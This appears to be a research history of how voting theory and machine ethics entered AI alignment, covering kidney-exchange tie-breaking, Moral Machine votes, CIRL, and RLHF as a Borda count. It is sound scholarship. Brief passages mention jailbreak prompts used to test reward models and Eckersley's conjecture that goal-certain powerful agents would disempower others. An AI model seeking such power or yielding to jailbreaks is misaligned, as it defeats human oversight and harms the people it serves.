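Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed two ways for AI to make moral decisions without new rules for every application. One was to extend game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. Their example was the trust game, in which the first player gets $100 and may give back any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to the second player, who may return some to the first. If the first player gives back $50 and the second returns $75 of the resulting $150, the first ends up with $125. In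 the simplest analysis, both players care only about their own money, so the second would keep everything and the first, foreseeing this, would give nothing. In experiments, however, people generally give money in both roles.

Conitzer and colleagues thought that adding some concern for the other player's welfare would not fully capture why keeping the whole $150 seems wrong. Keeping it betrays a person who took a risk, so the judgment depends on what that person did earlier. In a method that Conitzer and two other researchers had published in 2008, a program solves the game, changes the players' preferences based on the solution, and solves it again. In the trust game, this makes the second player want the first to get back at least what she gave.

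That method worked only for two players who can both see everything that has happened. The standard diagrams of game theory also leave out some moral distinctions. If a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it towards another, the diagram treats both choices the same, because one person dies either way. Many people think diverting the train is worse, though. The team suggested marking one action at each decision as the passive one.

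The other proposal was to learn from labelled cases. Researchers would describe each dilemma by its morally relevant features, ask people which action is right, and train a program to predict their answers to new dilemmas. When people disagreed, the program could model each person's moral values and let the models vote. The team hoped the result might be better than any individual's judgment, because mistakes peculiar to one person would be outvoted. The two methods could also be combined by giving the learning program the verdict from game theory as another feature.

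Early results were modest. Kumar reports that the team's best program predicted people's moral ratings on a five-point scale 55 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for random guessing.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

The team's fullest example of learning from cases was kidney exchange. A man may want to give his wife a kidney that her body would reject, while another couple has the same problem. If each man's kidney suits the other's wife, the couples can swap. Exchanges in several countries use software to choose the swaps, usually aiming for as many transplants as possible. When several sets of swaps tie for the most transplants, the basic algorithm picks one arbitrarily. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used moral judgments to break these ties. They presented an earlier version at AAAI's 2018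 conference.

They began by asking 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to name four attributes of patients that a policy for allocating kidneys should consider and four that it should not. People named age 80 times as an attribute to consider and 10 times as one not to, though the survey had given age as an example. Health problems that people can partly control, such as those from diet or drug use, had 53 mentions for and 5 against, and other health problems had 44 for and 9 against. The next attribute, having dependants, had only 18 mentions for, so the researchers kept only the top three.

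They reduced each attribute to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people chose who should get the kidney in each pair.

The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players, to estimate a score for each kind of patient. If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that a respondent will pick the first with probability *p* / (*p* + *q*). For example, a young light drinker without cancer has a score of 1, and the same patient with a past cancer scores 0.236. The model predicts that about 81 per cent of respondents would favour the patient without cancer, since 1 / 1.236 is about 0.81.

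| Age | Drinking | Past skin cancer | Chosen, % of comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94 | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Yes | 77 | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 63 | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56 | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Yes | 44 | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Yes | 36 | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 24 | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Yes | 6 | 0.003 |

The adapted software first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that match that many. The researchers had not asked anyone whether one patient should ever come before two, so they did not let the scores decide such cases. This was wise, because with these scores one patient of the top kind would outweigh four of the next kind.

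Freedman and colleagues tested the software in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. The standard and adapted versions both matched about 62 per cent of patients overall. The standard version treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted version matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind. The difference mainly affected pairs that are hard to match, either because the patient has blood type O and can take only a type O kidney, or because the donor has type AB and can give only to an AB patient. The adapted version used its scores only to break ties, but this still made a large difference to some patients. Replacing the scores with almost equal ones in the same order barely changed the results, so the order of the scores mattered much more than their size.

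The researchers did not recommend using these weights on real patients. They said that doctors, patients, donors and others should help set them, and that online workers may not represent the public. They saw the method as a hybrid of the top-down and bottom-up approaches that Allen, Smit and Wallach had described, because people first name the features that matter and a program then learns from particular cases. One of their arguments against purely top-down rules resembled a concern in AI safety, that a computer told to minimise harm might decide that killing all humans would achieve this in the long run.

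None of this makes the popular ranking right. Respondents may have marked down heavy drinkers because they expected the transplant to fail, or because they thought these patients deserved their illness. A doctor might accept the medical reason and reject the punitive one, but the scores combine the two. Combining many answers removes mistakes that vary from person to person but not prejudices that most people share. Conitzer made this point in an interview that Kumar quotes, noting that the same tests would have produced much more racist and sexist answers a hundred years ago, and that in another hundred years people may find today's treatment of animals immoral.

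As a safeguard, the team had people choose the acceptable attributes before anyone compared patients, which kept race out. But this safeguard also depends on which views are popular. A patient's criminal record had nine mentions in favor and four against, and it was excluded only because few people thought of it.

### Ethical principles as votes and as limits

In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016), Rossi and four co-authors, including the psychologist Joshua Greene, asked how software that helps a group decide could also respect ethical principles, which they kept separate from the preferences people vote on. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues call this paper the first work they know of to connect computational social choice with ethical decisions.

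One of its ideas was to treat ethical principles as the preferences of an extra "dummy" agent. On the kidney committee, for example, this agent could cast a fourth ballot for the principle that disability should not count against a patient. That ballot would be a quarter of the vote, but in a survey of thousands it would have almost no influence. Designers could instead remove every option that violates the principle before the vote. Greene, Rossi and their co-authors doubted this would be enough because they thought ethical principles were too complex to state as simple limits on the options.

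Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Rossi and Kristen Brent Venable took an intermediate approach in a paper for the first AIES conference in 2018. They represented both a person's preferences and a set of ethical priorities as conditional preference networks, which are diagrams of how preferences depend on circumstances. For example, a patient might want the care robot to call the nurse if the missed medicine is insulin but to stay silent if it is a vitamin. Each diagram implies an order of the possible decisions, and the distance between two diagrams is roughly the number of pairs of decisions they order differently.

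If the distance is small enough, the system follows the person's preferences. Otherwise it moves down the person's list until it reaches a decision close enough to the ethically best one. Suppose a patient wants the robot never to report anything, but the ethical priorities rank reporting missed insulin first. The robot would reject "tell nobody" and might settle on the patient's next choice, "remind me in an hour, then call the nurse".

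In the Duke study, survey respondents supplied the moral content. Under this scheme, someone has to write the ethical priorities and decide how close to them is close enough, which again leaves a moral choice to the designers. The advantage is that a majority cannot outvote the priorities.

### A vote of 1.3 million people

Noothigattu and colleagues built the kind of vote among models that the Duke team had suggested, on a far larger scale. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should sacrifice. The data included 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people.

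Collecting these comparisons was the first of four steps. In the second, the researchers learned a model of each voter. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were children, doctors or dogs. A voter's model scores an outcome as a weighted sum of these features, with some random variation to allow for inconsistent answers. In the third step, they averaged all the voters' weights into one summary model, because a car that must act in a split second has no time to run 1.3 million models. In the fourth, the car scores the available outcomes with the summary model and chooses the highest-scoring one.

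Cycles cannot arise within the summary model. The researchers proved that several common voting rules, including the Borda count, would all accept the outcome with the highest score as a winner. They also proved that dropping some losing options would not change the Borda winner in this model, although it can in an ordinary Borda vote.

This solution relies on how strongly each voter weighs each feature, which Arrow's theorem leaves out. If the three committee members each gave their patients three, two and one points, the averages would tie at two, and the slightest difference in strength would decide who got the kidney. The strengths are also partly a product of the model. A voter who follows one rule strictly tends to get larger weights than a voter who wavers, and so counts for more in the average.

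In 3,000 test cases with two options, the summary model picked the same winner as a Borda vote based on the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time, and with ten options it did so 95.1 per cent of the time. Averaging the models therefore changed few results, but these figures don't measure how accurate the individual models were. Visitors had made only about 14 comparisons each. In simulations with artificial voters, the learned models found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent after 100. Some of the researchers also worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. Many of the people they consulted there made up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices.

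The objection that popularity does not make a judgment right applies here too. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the use of Moral Machine as a benchmark for ethical algorithms, because this treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed the vote as a last resort, for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it. This defence is reasonable for a car whose brakes have failed, but weaker for a kidney exchange, because its managers have time to debate the rules.

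### Whose views count

Seth Baum, who studies extreme risks at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made a more basic criticism in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He argued that society has no single moral view for a machine to discover. Designers have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and these decisions can greatly change how the machine behaves. They also can't leave these decisions to the machine, because it would need answers before it could start learning from people.

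The projects above support his argument. The Duke team collected views from paid online workers, while the voting-based system used those of anyone who visited a website, and neither could ask future generations. Measurement also mattered, since the Duke survey named age as an example and the Moral Machine pictures encouraged people to judge by sex and profession. Social choice still left designers with moral choices, but moved them from the content of morality to the design of the survey and the vote, where fewer people may notice them.

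Averaging the weights that represent voters' priorities favours majorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population with one majority and one minority, each with uniform views. Even when everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population. The more often the groups disagree about which of two outcomes is better, the smaller the share the minority wins. If people instead exaggerate to pull the average their way, the majority wins every disputed case in any stable result.

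In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) found a remedy in the "angular mean", which minimises the squared angle to the voters' arrows. The ordinary average minimises the squared straight-line distance instead. With two groups, the angular mean divides the angle between their arrows in proportion to the groups' sizes. The table applies both methods to a minority of 30 per cent.

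| Angle between the groups' arrows | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins, ordinary average | Disputes the minority wins, angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 30% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 30% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 30% |

The angular mean ensures that, over the long run, each group agrees with at least its proportional share of the rankings, however many groups there are. The proof assumes that the cases are spread evenly in all directions, so that no combination of features is more common than its opposite. No fixed set of weights can guarantee every group its share within each batch of cases.

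The problem may be smaller in practice than in theory. Baharav and colleagues tried five methods on three real datasets, about self-driving cars, kidneys and donated food. People's weights were similar enough that every method gave all groups their share. The methods differed clearly only after the researchers selected data to create more disagreement. Proportionality also protects voters, not the people affected by the decisions. If 30 per cent of voters wanted to rank patients by race, a proportional rule would give them their way in 30 per cent of disputes.

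### Answers that change

All these methods assume that a person's answers reliably reflect what that person thinks. The Duke group, by then working with Conitzer and Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon University, later tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). They gave people 60 kidney comparisons per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated the same six comparisons in every session.

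In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, hardly anyone changed their answers on the easy cases. On the three controversial ones, 12 to 14 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual choice. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent across both studies, though the highest figure in the tables is about 14 per cent. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six cases.

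The inconsistency does not seem to come from haste, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In one case, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People were also less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by the respondent's own weights, as one would expect if they found these cases hard.

A different problem is that many people do not add up weights at all. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about who should get a kidney. Half used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before comparing patients. One treated a patient with one child and a patient with two as equal, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible for any child. A simple weighted sum cannot represent this, since it gives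 the second child as much weight as the first. Some participants counted children only if the patient was young.

Four of the 20 changed their minds while explaining their views, and six had doubts about their own decisions. The interviews also confirmed that people count past drinking against patients for different reasons. Some took it as a sign that the patient would not look after a new kidney, and others thought patients should be held responsible for their drinking. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in these decisions, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

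Better models can deal with part of this. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes models that make weaker assumptions about how people compare two options and are designed to capture the rules people use. These models predicted people's choices in kidney decisions at least as well as other methods.

These methods do not settle which answer to use when a person answers the same case in two ways. Ten years after the FLI grant, OpenAI helped fund a larger study of this question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices. These models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher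 for people whose answers and underlying weights both shifted than for people who were stable in both. A single model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it predicted every group worse than the individual models did.

Random inconsistency in people's answers probably had little effect on the top and bottom of the Duke team's kidney ranking, where respondents chose one kind of patient in 94 per cent of comparisons and another in 6 per cent. It matters more in close cases, and for a system that models each voter from 14 answers.

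Some changes may be systematic, since many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. If they were tired, a system should follow their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Their choices would look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

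## How social choice entered alignment research

Conitzer and Rossi studied groups of people who disagree from the start, while Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley began with one person and one robot because even that case was unsolved. The Berkeley group studied disagreement among people later, drawing mostly on economics and statistics, and researchers didn't properly connect the two lines of work until 2023.

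### One person, then two

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both players get the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot begins with a range of guesses and narrows them by watching the human act.

The game corrects two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopted the goals it observed might learn to seek coffee for itself, whereas the robot in the game aims for the human to have coffee. Second, the ordinary method assumes that the human does the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching, which is often a poor way to teach.

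In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If the robot assumed she was choosing as if alone, and initially considered every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, it would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, a robot that expects her to be teaching will infer that she has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50.

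Good teaching is not enough when there are two people. Suppose θ is 0.9 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, and the robot has learned both values exactly.

| Robot makes | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 81 | 27 | 108 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 staples | 9 | 63 | 72 |

A robot that maximises the total makes 90 paperclips, while one that does the best it can for whichever of Alice and Bob is worse off makes 50 of each. More data about Alice and Bob would not settle which outcome to choose, so someone has to pick a rule for combining their interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a robot that serves a group with competing objectives as an interesting extension, "akin to mechanism design" (the branch of economics that designs rules for people with their own interests), but did not pursue it.

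### When people disagree about the facts

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if people agree on how likely each outcome is, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂, with weights that stay fixed.

The theorem holds for a geometric reason. Each policy is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The machine can choose between two policies at random, so it can also reach every point on the line between them, and the points fill a shape without dents. At any point on the shape's upper edge, a straight line touches the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. The theorem does not determine which weights are right. In the office example, equal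 weights lead to 90 paperclips, while any weight for Bob between about 0.57 and 0.76 leads to 50 of each.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) asked what happens when people disagree about the facts. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 27, so both prefer this. A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot offer them both an expected 27, because the colour doesn't affect how much either enjoys the cake.

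Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) presented the general result in a conference paper, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. To stay Pareto optimal, the machine must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the machine then observed.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5, and Alice puts the chance of rain at 0.9 while Bob puts it at 0.3. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, they are 0.9 and 0.1. If the first day had been dry, Bob's weight would have risen to 0.875. A statistician would use the same arithmetic to decide how much to trust each person's forecasts, but here the weights also determine how much priority the machine gives to each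 person's wishes.

This challenges the idea that a shared machine should treat its owners equally. Alice's better forecast is not a moral reason to count her wishes three times as heavily as Bob's. People with poor information would gradually lose influence, and anyone who called an event impossible would lose all influence if it happened. The designers could keep the weights equal, but they might then give up an agreement that both owners would prefer at the start.

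Bob's loss could be defended as the result of a bet he accepted, but only if he knew what Alice believed and still disagreed with her. The theorem assumes this, but it would often be false for a family buying a household robot.

Desai and colleagues also tested a simple agent on a grid that simulates a frozen lake. One owner, Alice, wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The other, Bob, wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five failed. The agent set off towards goal 2. After eight successful moves in a row, to which Bob would have assigned a probability of about 17 per cent, it turned towards goal 1, and Bob's expected reward fell sharply. In another run the first move failed, so Alice's weight immediately dropped to zero. The researchers acknowledged that an owner in this position may be tempted to abandon the agreement.

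Critch hoped the work would encourage cooperation. He feared that two countries unable to agree on a shared AI system would each race to build their own and neglect safety. He was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when he found the first version of the result, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2017). He and Russell thought the mathematics was so simple that more easy discoveries probably remained in "machine implementable social choice theory".

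### Principles that form a cycle

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, studied a conflict that can arise within one person's moral views. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) drew on a proof by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that several attractive principles for comparing populations contradict one another. Eckersley set Arrow's theorem aside because its assumptions may not apply to AI systems.

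The simplest of these proofs uses four principles. To illustrate it, start with 100 people whose welfare is 100, a very happy group.

- Raise them to 101 and add a large number of people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This makes things no worse, since the original people gain and the others have lives worth living.
- Move everyone to 2. If the newcomers are numerous enough, the gain in equality makes this no worse.
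- Raise everyone to 3. This is better, because everyone gains.
- Compare the result with the original 100 people. Many would say that some very happy population is at least as good as any number of people at 3. Suppose the original group is one.

Together, the four principles therefore imply that the final population is better than the original and that the original is at least as good as the final one, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four.

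Eckersley thought this was already a practical problem for software that allocates money or doctors' time, because such decisions affect how long and how well people live. Learning from people's answers does not remove the problem, since those answers contain the same conflict. A system that turns them into a utility function must break one of the principles.

He proposed that such systems keep some uncertainty about what is better. One way is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two comparisons in the cycle must be left unranked, because if only one were, the others would determine it. Another is to attach probabilities to the comparisons. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the principles' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one principle must have a probability of 25 per cent or more. For a cycle of *n* principles,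 the figure is 1/*n*.

A machine could then ask for supervision whenever its best option leads by too small a margin. Eckersley also conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents certain of an open-ended goal would almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain agents would do so only when others probably threatened a wide range of goals.

Eckersley's theorems show how much uncertainty is needed but not how to act on it, and a supervisor asked to decide faces the same four principles. Another way out is to reject one of the principles. Some philosophers accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, happy one. Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build that answer into a machine while people disagree so much, which brings back the question of whose views count.

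### Critch's scores

In 2020, Critch scored ten areas of AI research by how much they would help "existential safety", meaning the prevention of risks from AI that are at least as bad as human extinction. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Before that, he had spent two years working with David Krueger on a report about the relevance of 29 research directions to such risks. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Critch and Russell worked, announced the report in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety”* (2020).

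| Research area | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 3 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 |
| Theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 |
| Learning with several AI agents | 2 | 4 |
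| Preference learning | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 |

Safety researchers had put much of their effort into preference learning, which includes inverse reinforcement learning. Critch gave it a score of 1 because he expected companies to develop it anyway to sell products and advertisements. He thought progress in aligning one system with one user would speed up the release of powerful AI and leave less time for treaties.

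Critch's case for social choice starts from a scenario in which that kind of alignment succeeds. Companies sell systems that do what each customer wants, and the systems spread widely. Their interactions become too fast and complicated for people to follow, so society needs algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. Someone then has to write down what those algorithms should protect, and Critch considered social choice the most mature area of computer science for that work. He also thought governments were more likely to demand something of companies once researchers had shown it was possible.

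The argument depends on companies solving alignment with individual users for their own reasons. A reader who doubts this would give preference learning a much higher score. Critch was right, though, that the method was about to become popular.

### A voting rule inside chatbots

By 2024 the leading AI companies were all using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train their chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. A program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the replies people prefer, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which the Duke team had used to score kidney patients.

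The standard method of training a reward model assumes that each reply has one true score and that people's disagreements are noise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people actually want different things, the reward model ranks replies by Borda count, the average rate at which they win comparisons.

Suppose 55 per cent of people rank three replies A, B, C and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A.

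| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers answer A to each of the other answers, but the reward model scores answer B highest, so the chatbot learns to answer with B.

When the model fits the data as well as it can, the average win rate it predicts for each reply equals the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen evenly and a model free to give any reply any score. The eight kinds of patient in the kidney data also rank in the same order by score as by share of comparisons won.

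B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 45 per cent put A last. But B's victory depends on C. If people had compared only A and B, A would have won. C could be a clumsier wording of B's answer, which everyone ranks just below B, and B gains by beating it every time. A's supporters can also make A win by falsely ranking B last, which changes the averages to 55 per cent for A, 50 for C and 45 for B.

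The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so it learns to mention the grant less. This spares the majority a small annoyance but harms the minority a great deal. No method can reliably correct the error from comparisons alone, because a mild preference and a strong one produce the same answer.

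They tested a related problem on data from Anthropic, in which some people had judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful reply in 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 52.4 per cent for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

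Their remedy was to have the model predict a range of scores for each reply and judge the reply by the low end. This penalises replies that do well by one standard and badly by the other. In the better version, the rate dropped to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The test covered reward models, not finished chatbots.

### The call of 2024

In December 2023, researchers met in Berkeley for a workshop on social choice for AI ethics and safety. Open Philanthropy paid for much of it, and CHAI contributed. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Conitzer, Freedman and ten others, including Russell, came out of the workshop. It argues that developers already combine people's preferences whenever they train a reward model, and should do it openly with a rule they can defend.

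They propose two ways to add such a rule to RLHF. In the first, members of a jury could rank the same replies, and a voting rule could combine their rankings into one before the reward model is trained on it. In the second, a program could learn to predict how people with different characteristics would rate a reply, then combine its predictions for a representative sample of everyone the system affects. The second design resembles the vote among models that Noothigattu and colleagues had built for self-driving cars. A chatbot could run a simulated vote each time it answers.

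The 12 researchers also suggest treating ethical principles as voters when judging replies, an idea they take from Greene, Rossi and their co-authors. This approach might suit Constitutional AI, in which a company writes down principles and an AI system uses them to judge replies.

The paper does not recommend a particular voting rule. In its main example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules produce three different winners. A company could therefore adopt social choice and still pick the rule that gives the answer it wants, unless it commits to a rule in advance.

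### Theory ahead of practice

Theorists have since found that small details of training can change the voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and point out that many developers collect several judgments on each pair of replies and keep only the majority's answer. The reward model then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In the example above, keeping only the majority's answer is alone enough to make A the winner instead of B.

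Real reward models can also fail in a way that the Borda count cannot. They have to score replies they have never seen, so they calculate scores from general features, and adjusting the model to improve one score changes others. In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that such a model can rank one reply below another even when everyone prefers the first. Their proof covers models that add up weighted features, and later work extended it to more complex models.

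Near-copies are another problem, because chatbots can easily produce many versions of one answer. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. This keeps scores stable when someone adds a near-copy, but the designers must first decide how similar two replies have to be to count as near-copies.

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It trains a chatbot so that people would prefer its replies to any rival's at least half the time. When majority preferences form a cycle, as on the kidney committee, it chooses at random, giving Ana, Ben and Chloe a one in three chance each. Halpern and colleagues report that, when each person makes one comparison, no method has a better worst-case guarantee on how far average satisfaction falls short of what it could be. For a simplified form of RLHF, the worst case is at least about twice as bad when people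 choose consistently, because consistent choices hide how strong a preference is.

Nash learning still favours majorities. In the example above, it would always answer with A, which 45 per cent of people like least. To protect minorities, developers need more than one comparison from each person, because a single comparison cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one that is bitterly divided. Two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart under fairly mild conditions.

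These results mostly concern worst cases, and the practical gains are less certain. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists seven papers on undesirable effects of RLHF, such as giving minorities too little weight. But the five methods that Baharav and colleagues tried on real data hardly differed.

There is little sign that AI laboratories have adopted explicit voting rules. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that social choice methods are rarely part of RLHF. Anthropic came close with Collective Constitutional AI, which lets members of the public help write a chatbot's principles, but the same paper notes that the process does not draw on established results from social choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some alternatives to standard RLHF as not yet settled practice. Companies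 may use methods they have not published, and Halpern works at Google Research.

### Who carried the idea across

The 2024 paper drew most on the researchers who had earlier linked the two fields, since Conitzer and Russell were both authors. Rachel Freedman, who led the kidney study with Conitzer's group, had since joined CHAI. The paper cites that study, Rossi's work with Greene and the self-driving car vote, so people working on alignment clearly knew of methods from machine ethics.

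Ariel Procaccia also links the two fields directly. He co-wrote the 2017 paper on self-driving cars, and later the 2024 proof about unanimous preferences and the 2026 survey. The reward models in the proof have the same form as the voter models in the car paper. Procaccia took up alignment too late to count as working in both fields between 2015 and 2020, but he brought more of the mathematics from machine ethics into alignment than most of the researchers who do count.

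The Borda result had a different history. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equation behind it in the 1920s, and several statisticians rediscovered it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues as well as the Berkeley work. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite similar results from 2014. They also cite a 2005 paper on voting by Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, so they knew of computational social choice, but their theorem does not build on the moral AI projects at Duke. Hadfield-Menell, who had set aside the problem of many people in 2016, was one of Siththaranjan's two coauthors.

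The work on people with different beliefs came from economics and had few links to the rest of this research. Desai and colleagues cite Harsanyi but not Conitzer, Rossi or Procaccia. The 2024 paper does not cite their theorem, though Russell was an author of both, and it does not cite Eckersley's theorem either. Eckersley had read some machine ethics and thanked Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan for comments, but he took his central idea from population ethics.

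The brokers therefore did more to bring people together than to develop the theorems. Their paper has become a standard reference. Even *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which surveys a much wider field, cites it for the view that disagreement calls for a principled rule. But in 2024, nine years after the Puerto Rico meeting, Conitzer and colleagues still described the communities whose work they needed as "so far mostly disjoint".

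## What ethicists told safety researchers, and the replies

At FLI's meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Wendell Wallach found hardly anyone from machine ethics, although the field was more than a decade old. Few guests worked on other areas of machine safety either, such as engineering ethics, coordination between pilots and autopilots, or "normal accidents", which happen in complicated systems even when nobody has done anything wrong. Wallach and colleagues suggest that the organisers either knew little about this work or did not consider it a high priority.

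Ignorance and different priorities are probably both part of the explanation. The distinction matters because introductions can help with ignorance but do little to change priorities. Few AI researchers knew about machine ethics when they took up value alignment, and they thought the Puerto Rico meeting unusually open to outsiders. But the meeting's main subject was the safety of AGI, and most machine ethicists worked on nearer-term problems. In *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines*, an interview by Shelton (2016), Wallach partly credited worry about AGI for his own audience, saying that the few scholars calling for responsible innovation in AI had been "in the wilderness" until concern about superintelligence revived.

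### Three workshops at Hastings

Wallach wanted to bring the missing people together with the safety researchers. He recalled in Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a panel discussion of the workshops' results, that the idea began in a conversation with Stuart Russell. They applied to FLI with Bart Selman, and the law professor Gary Marchant joined as the fourth chair. Each of the three workshops lasted two days and had 20 to 25 participants. The first was probably in April 2016, the date given by Russell and in Wallach's slides.

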